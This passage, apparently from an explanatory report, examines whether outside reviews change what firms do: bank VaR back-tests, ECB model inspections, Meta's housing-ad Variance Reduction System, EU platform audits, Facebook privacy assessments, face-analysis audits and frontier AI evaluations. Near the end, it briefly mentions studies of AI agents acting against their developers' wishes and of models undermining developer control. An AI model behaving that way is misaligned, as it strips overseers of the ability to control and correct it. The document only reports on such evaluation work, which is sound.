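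The scandal may also hurt a reviewer's business less than the argument assumes. The three largest credit rating agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% at the end of 2023, despite the worst failure in their history. Government bonds dominate that total, however. In asset-backed securities, two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, had about a third of the ratings by 2023, though part of this reflects a change in how DBRS classifies its ratings. It is also unclear from market share alone whether issuers switched to them for better judgement or for more generous ratings.

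Concern for reputation made matters worse at Moody's, where the committee kept the CPDO ratings high because a downgrade would have exposed the error. Fear of embarrassment gives an agency good reason to avoid mistakes, but also a reason to hide those it has already made.

It also matters whose opinion the reviewer cares about. A rating agency needs investors to trust it, but the issuer decides whether it gets the work. A Gujarat auditor known for strictness might have impressed the regulator and lost most of its clients. Some auditors in the experiment worked under both systems at the same time. They had the same reputation at every factory, but they reported more honestly where the factory had neither chosen nor paid them.

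## Reviews with binding consequences

In Gujarat, honest audits mattered partly because the regulator could order a factory to close. Few of the reviewers described so far have had the backing of such power. But banks must hold more capital when their trading models fail a routine test, and the European Central Bank (ECB) can order a bank to repair a model. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted a court order to change how it shows housing advertisements. In all three cases, firms bore a financial cost or changed a system they were using. However, banks still found it worthwhile to understate their risks, and Meta's targets left out some of what matters to the people who see the ads.

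### Counting a trading model's bad days

Banks need capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses on their trading. Since the 1990s regulators have let approved banks calculate how much they need with their own models, which tempts them to choose models that show little risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international capital standards, responded in 1996 with a compulsory back-test. It thought back-testing offered the best opportunity to give banks suitable incentives.

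Under the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's trading loss with its one-day value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. To calculate its capital requirement, the bank multiplies its model's average risk estimate by a number that depends on how many exceptions it had over 250 trading days, about a year.

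| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Chance that a correct model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | – |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.025% |

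If the model's average estimate is $100 million, the bank needs $150 million of capital with four exceptions and $200 million with ten. The current multipliers are about half the original ones, but banks now apply them to a different measure, the average loss on the very worst days in a period of market stress. The relative penalty has hardly changed. Under both schedules, five exceptions add 13% to the requirement and ten add a third.

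The last column follows from the binomial distribution. A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day, so if the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more in 10.8% of years. The amber zone therefore penalises about one sound model in nine each year. A stricter model would be safer, but a higher threshold would let more bad models through, and many already get through. If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee discusses these two kinds of error in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

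The Committee also made the count hard to manipulate. If a bank cannot produce its profit or its VaR for a day, that day counts as an exception, whereas New York's hiring auditors leave out applicants with missing data. Banks must also count exceptions separately, using the losses they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The larger count applies, so traders cannot hide a bad estimate with lucky trades during the day. A bank can ask to disregard an exception only if it sprang from a risk that the model cannot capture and the bank holds separate capital for that risk that exceeds the loss.

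In the red zone, supervisors must either raise the multiplier or forbid the bank to use the model for this purpose. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch to the regulators' standard formula. A desk must also switch if its model explains its daily profits and losses too poorly, and it can return to its own model only after passing both tests. These standards apply once national regulators adopt them.

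### When understating risk still pays

A bank can still gain by making its model slightly too optimistic. Suppose a correct model would give an average estimate of $100 million, but the bank's estimates are all 10% too low. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, they exceed this model's VaR on about 1.8% of days. The bank can expect four or five exceptions a year and has a 53% chance of staying in the green zone. On average, its multiplier is 1.63 and its capital requirement is $147 million (1.63 × 90), compared with $153 million under the correct model.

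The bank also benefits from the lower estimates immediately but is penalized for exceptions only after they happen. In terms of the earlier inequality, *C* < *p* × *F*, the back-test makes a penalty almost certain once a bank has enough exceptions, but the penalty is modest. A supervisor's power to stop the bank from using the model is probably a stronger deterrent.

Banks appear to have responded to this incentive. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported VaR significantly more often in the following quarter. Banks understated their risk most when the whole financial system was under stress. Turbulent markets can reduce a bank's capital and cause exceptions even if the bank reports its risk honestly. To separate the two explanations, the researchers also used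 a jump in the Basel penalties, which changes how much a bank gains by understating its risk. The results again suggested that banks understated risk to save capital.

The test doesn't measure the size of losses. If a bank's VaR is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million both count as one exception. A trader could therefore pass by selling insurance against rare disasters, which makes a little money on most days and occasionally loses a very large amount. The newer capital measure makes this strategy more expensive because it averages the worst losses, but the back-test still counts only the days on which losses exceed VaR.

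### The European Central Bank's inspections

Banks also use their own models to set capital for ordinary loans, where a back-test can take years. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied loans in Germany, where banks adopted such models at different times after 2007. The banks systematically underestimated risk in the figures they gave to regulators, and those that gained most from doing so underestimated it more. In an earlier version, actual default rates exceeded predicted ones by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans assessed with these models defaulted more often than others but needed less capital.

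The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. An honest mistake in the model would have affected the interest rate as well as the capital held against the loan.

The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, started reviewing their internal models in 2016 and published the results in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They examined models of losses on loans, on trading, and from the other party to a financial contract failing to pay. According to the ECB (2021), they made more than 5,000 findings and considered about a third of them material, for example to the bank's capital requirement.

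The ECB then issued binding measures that required banks to correct the problems by set deadlines. According to the ECB (2021), the measures raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Banks calculate risk-weighted assets by counting each loan or other asset in proportion to its risk, so a safe mortgage counts for much less than a risky business loan. Regulators set minimum capital as a share of this total. GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021) put the resulting fall in banks' core capital ratios at 0.71 percentage points.

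For example, suppose a bank has €14 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, half of them calculated with models that the ECB investigated. Its capital ratio is 14%. If the ECB's measures raise the investigated half by 12%, the total becomes €106 billion and the ratio falls to 13.2%. To get back to 14%, the bank has to add €840 million of capital or reduce its lending, whether or not it agrees with the inspectors.

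Few other reviews have produced a consequence this large. The higher total shows that banks had to report more risk, but it doesn't show that every model became more accurate. The ECB was also assessing its own project. It concluded that banks could keep using their internal models, some with restrictions or other measures. Most of the effect came from corrections and extra capital, which a count of withdrawn models would have missed.

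The ECB later revised its guide to internal models, and since January 2025 the EU has been phasing in a limit on how much capital banks can save by using them. When the limit applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure the standard formulas would give. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. It then gains nothing by making the models more optimistic. The limit also reduces the benefit of a model that correctly identifies very safe loans.

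### Meta's housing ads

Meta's case involved harm closer to what fair lending reviewers look for. An advertiser chooses which users may see an ad, and Meta's algorithms then select which of them do, partly by predicting who will click. Because of these predictions, an ad for a flat can go mainly to white users even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta settled the same day without admitting liability.

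An earlier settlement, which Meta reached with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, focused on advertisers' choices. Meta agreed to restrict the options for targeting housing ads and to modify a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later outside audit that found the modified tool still produced biased audiences. Lenders had a similar experience when they tried to narrow racial gaps by removing a few inputs from their models.

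The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) addressed the results instead. Meta had to stop using the modified tool for housing ads and build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings an ad's actual audience closer to the mix of users who could have seen it. The civil penalty was only $115,054, the maximum under the Act, so the pressure to comply came from a court's power to enforce the agreement. If the two sides did not agree on numerical targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its case.

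For each ad, Meta first works out the eligible audience's share of each racial or ethnic group, giving more weight to users who see more ads on its platforms. It then compares these shares with the groups' shares of the times the ad was shown, called impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
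|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In this example the differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible audience. Meta makes the same calculation for men and women. It does not record race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

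Ads compete in an automatic auction each time Meta has space to show one. If an ad is reaching too few members of a group, the VRS raises the ad's bid for users when showing it to them is predicted to reduce the variance, and it can lower the bid for others. The component that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the ad's latest variance measurements. It does not receive any individual's race or sex.

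### Eight targets and a paid reviewer

The parties agreed on targets in January 2023, with lower ones for the first months. The targets set a minimum share of housing ads that must have a variance of 10% or less, and another minimum share for a variance of 5% or less. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer and paid it, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice, and a judge would have chosen if they had disagreed. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024, reports that Meta met all eight targets.

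| Variance no higher than | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but it had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results depended on how Meta sampled users and how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, though it judged Meta's choices reasonable. Some samples were smaller than Meta had requested, and Meta left some impressions out of the calculation. Guidehouse calculated the most these problems could have improved the results and found that Meta would still have met its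 targets without that improvement.

Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse could do little to check the totals, since it had no direct access to Meta's systems and ran no test ads. The agreement did let Guidehouse request any information it needed to verify the targets, and the Justice Department stressed that the court could settle disputes over access. Guidehouse therefore had stronger rights than most auditors, but only to check those eight numbers.

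Meta would have faced no automatic penalty for missing a target. After the first miss, it would have had to explain what caused it and how it planned to fix the problem. After two misses in a row, the government could have started a dispute procedure, given Meta at least 60 days to resolve the matter, and then asked the court for a remedy. The settlement did require Meta to build the system and meet the targets, and Meta had the system running within about six months. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that reducing the bias had always depended on Meta's will, not on feasibility.

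### The same system without a binding target

Meta's results do not show how many ads would have met the limits without the VRS. Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, therefore ran the same ads with and without it. They made 36 comparisons, using ads for things such as golf, university courses, insurance and hair care. They turned the VRS on by labelling an ad as a housing ad. They showed the two versions to similar but separate groups of North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex, so that the versions would not bid against each other.

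The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the VRS, but below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the VRS, so the targets for sex may have required much less change than those for race.

These figures should be read with some caution because Meta does not disclose each group's share of the users eligible to see an ad. The researchers estimated those shares by averaging the results of the ads run with the VRS on, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the benchmark. The change in who saw the ads is firmer evidence. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair product ad without the VRS and 43–44% with it, when the researchers labelled the ad as a housing ad.

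Meta had also promised to use the VRS for job and credit ads, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The settlement did not require this or set targets for those ads. When the researchers labelled the same hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without the system, and the variance stayed above 10%.

Meta nominally extended the system to categories without binding targets, but achieved little of the same effect there. Because the company, the technology and the ad were the same, this is unusually direct evidence that the binding targets mattered. However, the comparison covers only one ad and three groups of voters, and Meta may have had other reasons to treat the categories differently.

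### What the targets left out

The VRS also made ads more expensive. With it on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The researchers examined six comparisons of the hair product ad more closely. In four, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS than without it. Meta can meet a target for equal shares by showing an ad less to the better-served group, without showing it more to anyone else.

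The eight targets covered neither cost nor the number of people reached. The settlement measures impressions, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly equal by sex. The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could let the largest 19% exceed the 10% limit for race and still meet its target of keeping 81% of ads within it. Imana and colleagues found no evidence that Meta had done this, and Guidehouse could check by counting impressions as well as ads.

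They also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget and found that it reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. The comparison was small, but it suggests that Meta's method was not the cheapest way to narrow the gaps. The settlement did not require Meta to look for a better one. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), an explainer based on their study, is meant to help lawyers and enforcement agencies make better choices in such cases.

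Targets like these narrow a firm's attention to what someone measures, which is a good reason to measure the right thing and to limit obvious side effects, for example by setting a minimum number of people reached. The case for doing without targets is weaker, because the job and credit ads had no published targets and improved little on the measure that worked for housing.

### After June 2026

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after it approved the settlement. Unless the parties extended the term, Meta can now weaken the VRS or switch it off without breaching the agreement. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to sue over the matter lasted only as long as the settlement. But a new case would depend partly on disparate impact, which federal agencies are now under orders to avoid enforcing.

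Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system is still running or what targets Meta uses. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found only two modified sentences between the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's rules for housing, job and financial ads, but these rules apply to advertisers and do not cover how Meta's algorithms choose an audience. Outsiders could find out by repeating the Princeton and USC experiment, which used an ordinary advertiser's account. At $20 an ad, its 36 main comparisons would cost about $1,440.

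## Audits that must be published and answered

Meta had to satisfy the Justice Department and a court about its housing ads. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year, publish the audit report and say what they will do about it. They can refuse the auditor's recommendations if they give reasons. Platforms have fixed many small faults this way, but there is no well-documented case of an audit changing how a platform's algorithm chooses what people see.

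### The yearly audit

The duty applies to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission, which enforces the Act against them, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of these services in August 2026. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also explain how their recommender systems choose what to show each user, and offer a version that does not rely on profiling.

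The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty, and a single negative makes the overall opinion on the service negative. Unless an opinion is positive, the auditor should recommend what to do and by when. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that sets out how it will implement each recommendation or, if it refuses, justifies the refusal and describes any alternative.

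The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but disagreeing with its auditor is not in itself a breach. Platforms may also black out sensitive passages before publication. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman criticized the Commission for refusing to reconsider whether to release the passages that X, formerly Twitter, had blacked out in a report on its compliance.

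### How often opinions were negative

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024 (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). The results of the first two rounds come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work, so its counts are more trustworthy than its view that compliance is steadily improving.

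| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Overall opinions are nearly always negative because each service has so many duties. Google's five services had 352 in total in 2025, or about 70 each. If each duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, 99% of services would receive at least one. Google objects, with some justification, that this makes a service with one badly kept document look like a serious offender.

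The fall from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms fixed problems, but the second round also included four new services, and the percentages exclude duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. Some results got worse. For example, the share of negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal.

Auditors often withheld an opinion because the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Their industry group recommends this approach, and Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) objects that nothing in the Act explicitly lets auditors skip a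 duty for this reason. An independent opinion would be most useful on these duties, because an investigation suggests that something may be wrong.

### What the auditors tested

EY agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so it judged Facebook largely by Meta's definitions. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance where EY told Meta it had misread the law.

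Some of the tests used small samples. EY generally allowed Google's services an error rate of up to 5%. It checked 30 decisions on reports of illegal content at Google Maps, Play and Shopping, and found two in which Google had not explained how to appeal. That is 6.7%, so EY gave a negative opinion. But a service that made this mistake in 10% of cases would still have an 18% chance of passing, with no more than one error in 30.

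Recommender systems are harder to check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested users' control over recommendations on four services in the first round. For YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence, but did not say how large it was. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the option. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its system during the year. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, and EY gave the other three services positive ones.

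On the published evidence, a platform did better when its auditor looked less closely, although Solarova and colleagues could not see the confidential annexes, which may contain better tests. Campaigners had also pointed out that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of a feed without profiling, a problem EY did not mention. All three accounting firms said in first-round reports that they offered no assurance about the design or operation of the algorithms.

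### What the platforms changed

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) states that Google had already fixed 18 of the 21 negative findings from its second audit, 11 of them before the audit ended. Nine of those 11 dated from the first audit, so some recommendations led to action. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) describes both fixes and refusals.

| Service | Recommendation | Answer |
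|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Let all users of the Android app report illegal e-books there | Restored the missing option |
| Google Maps | Name "recency" as a factor in recommendations | Agreed to review and amend the explanation |
| All five Google services | Document the reasons for risk scores better | Expanded the explanations |
| X | Explain the recommender system in the terms of service | Added a short passage |
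| X | Assess the risks of each recommender system | Refused while the Commission was investigating |
| X | Introduce strong age checks | Refused, partly because official guidance was still to come |

Google Play's restored option is a modest change to the deployed system, because users can again report a book from the app. Google also fixed a fault that had prevented it from prioritising reports from officially recognised experts. The new explanations may help users understand their recommendations, but the algorithm can still recommend the same things.

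Auditors gave no negative opinions on the recommender duties in 2025, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the duty. KPMG reports that most services now offer recommendations without profiling. This is a real change for users who choose that option, but the Act already required it, so the change cannot be credited to the audits alone. A platform can also meet these duties while its main algorithm promotes harmful content. To check for this, an auditor would need measurements that platforms rarely publish. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the second round of risk reports and found no figures for how much the systems amplified content, and no comparison with what users would have seen otherwise.

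X's auditor in 2024, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. It had not seen evidence that X assessed its risks robustly. It also recommended that X examine its policy of showing some borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them. X had treated this policy only as a safeguard. X rejected these recommendations because the Commission might later interpret the law differently.

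X then hired another auditor, BDO, which made no recommendations in 2025 and gave no opinion on ten duties under investigation. For another 14 duties, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures, because it had seen no occasion when X needed them, according to X (2025). One of these duties was to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. It is hard to believe that a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months.

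X may have had ordinary reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules even require firms to rotate auditors. But the law let X replace a critical reviewer after one year, and the public learned much less from the next report. The duty to answer still had some value, because X had to give reasons and anyone can see which recommendations it refused, whereas a lender's memo rejecting a fairer credit model normally stays private. A third round of reports is now available, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that should make it easier to check whether platforms kept their promises.

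### Fines based on other evidence

No Commission fine is known to have relied on an audit. Albert explains that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, though audits may add to the background. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches (EU Law Analysis, 2025). One concerned X's public register of advertisements, which lacked essential data and was hard to use. FTI, the strictest auditor, had noticed faults in the register but rated it "positive with comments", a milder judgment than the Commission's.

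The Commission's largest fine by July 2026 was the €550 million it imposed on the marketplace AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). In the first round of audits, the company's auditor had withheld its opinion on how AliExpress managed systemic risks. Temu, another marketplace, had published no audit report by December 2025, and the Commission later fined it €200 million.

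Pressure from the Commission has changed products more visibly than the audits have. TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data. After its fine, Temu promised to examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026), but it has not yet promised to change those systems. In July 2026 the Commission announced findings against the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, including their personalised recommendations (MediaPost's *EU Commission*, 2026).

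### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had used outside reviews for years before the DSA, but the public saw much less of them. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, required an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, which went to the FTC. The FTC released versions with many passages blacked out.

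PwC assessed Facebook's controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that the company was protecting users' information. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the maker of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz app, but it also collected data on their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could be affected. Most of the public heard about the transfer only in 2018.

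One misuse of data does not prove that an assessor was careless, since "reasonable assurance" is not a guarantee. But PwC had already found a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. It saw only limited evidence that Facebook checked how phone makers handled users' data, yet it approved the programme as a whole. The public version left out that finding, which Senator Ron Wyden disclosed in 2018. If the FTC had published it, researchers and journalists could have asked in 2013 what Facebook was doing about its partners.

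In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, although PwC had certified that it had one. Facebook paid $5 billion without admitting the allegations. Under the new order, the assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The FTC evidently thought the earlier arrangement had left the assessor too dependent on Facebook.

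### Naming face-analysis companies

Publicity has also changed products when no law required a review. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that classified faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made by far the most errors on darker-skinned women.

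In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results became public. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Software | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Same error, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
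| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies originally named had released new versions that made far fewer errors. The researchers tested the products that customers were using, so their results are direct evidence that the systems changed. The platform audits seldom provide such evidence. Anyone with ordinary customer access could repeat the test, and a journalist could report the result in one sentence.

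Whether being named caused the improvement is less certain. The two other companies, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates like those of the named companies in the first test, which fits that explanation. But nobody had tested them earlier, so their progress is unknown. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49% at the time of the first test, it would have fallen by as many percentage points as IBM's. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random, and some companies may have been preparing better versions anyway.

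The named companies also knew which test they had done badly on, so they could have improved their software on similar photographs without improving it as much on blurred or badly lit ones. The test covered only how well software guessed a person's sex, so a company could do well on it and still sell police a separate product that misidentifies suspects.

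## Reviews of frontier AI and what they have changed

The face-analysis researchers could test a company's product without asking, because any customer could use it. A reviewer of frontier AI often needs things that only the developer has, such as unreleased models, training records and versions without safeguards, and the developer usually decides who gets them. Outside testers have still led developers to repair several safeguards, mostly by reporting a specific flaw that engineers could fix quickly. It is much harder to find a case where an evaluator's general objection kept a finished model off the market.

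### What the law requires

Four texts matter most in December 2026, and none of them lets an outside evaluator veto a release.

| Text | Is outside review compulsory? | Who picks the reviewer? | Can a finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | No | The developer | No |
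| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Usually, for companies that sign its safety chapter | The developer | Not by itself, but the European Commission can act under the AI Act |
| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | No | Federal agencies run the process | Not formally |

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

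New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. In both states, a damning outside review creates legal trouble mainly for a developer that has broken its own published plan or misled people about its risks. Even these duties may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

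The EU code is stricter. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign the safety chapter promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Each company judges the results against limits it chose itself. It can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. An outside evaluator's finding could therefore lead to a model's withdrawal in the EU, but only if the Commission acted on it.

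The US framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The same agencies set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

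Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, including the advanced Chinese ones. As with New York's hiring law, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers a developer that skips this review.

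Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts in Congress to go further. Several companies have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but because this is a pledge, they are still free to set the terms.

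### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently those terms usually gave the developer control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause did not limit it to those grounds. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve a summary of GPT-5.6 tests by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

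Anthropic offered METR better terms in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

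Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners are backed by enforcement powers. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used the redaction clause to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

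METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the evidence missing from METR's work, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply it but accepted that this made the work hard for others to verify.

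Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would pay well for the details of faster research. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who doubts the estimate would need that evidence to check it, and for now has to trust METR's judgement.

Redaction mattered much less in an earlier review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company removed anything important to the conclusions. The report covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, and findings on that subject probably contain fewer trade secrets than a study of research speed.

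### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed with four organisations in November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
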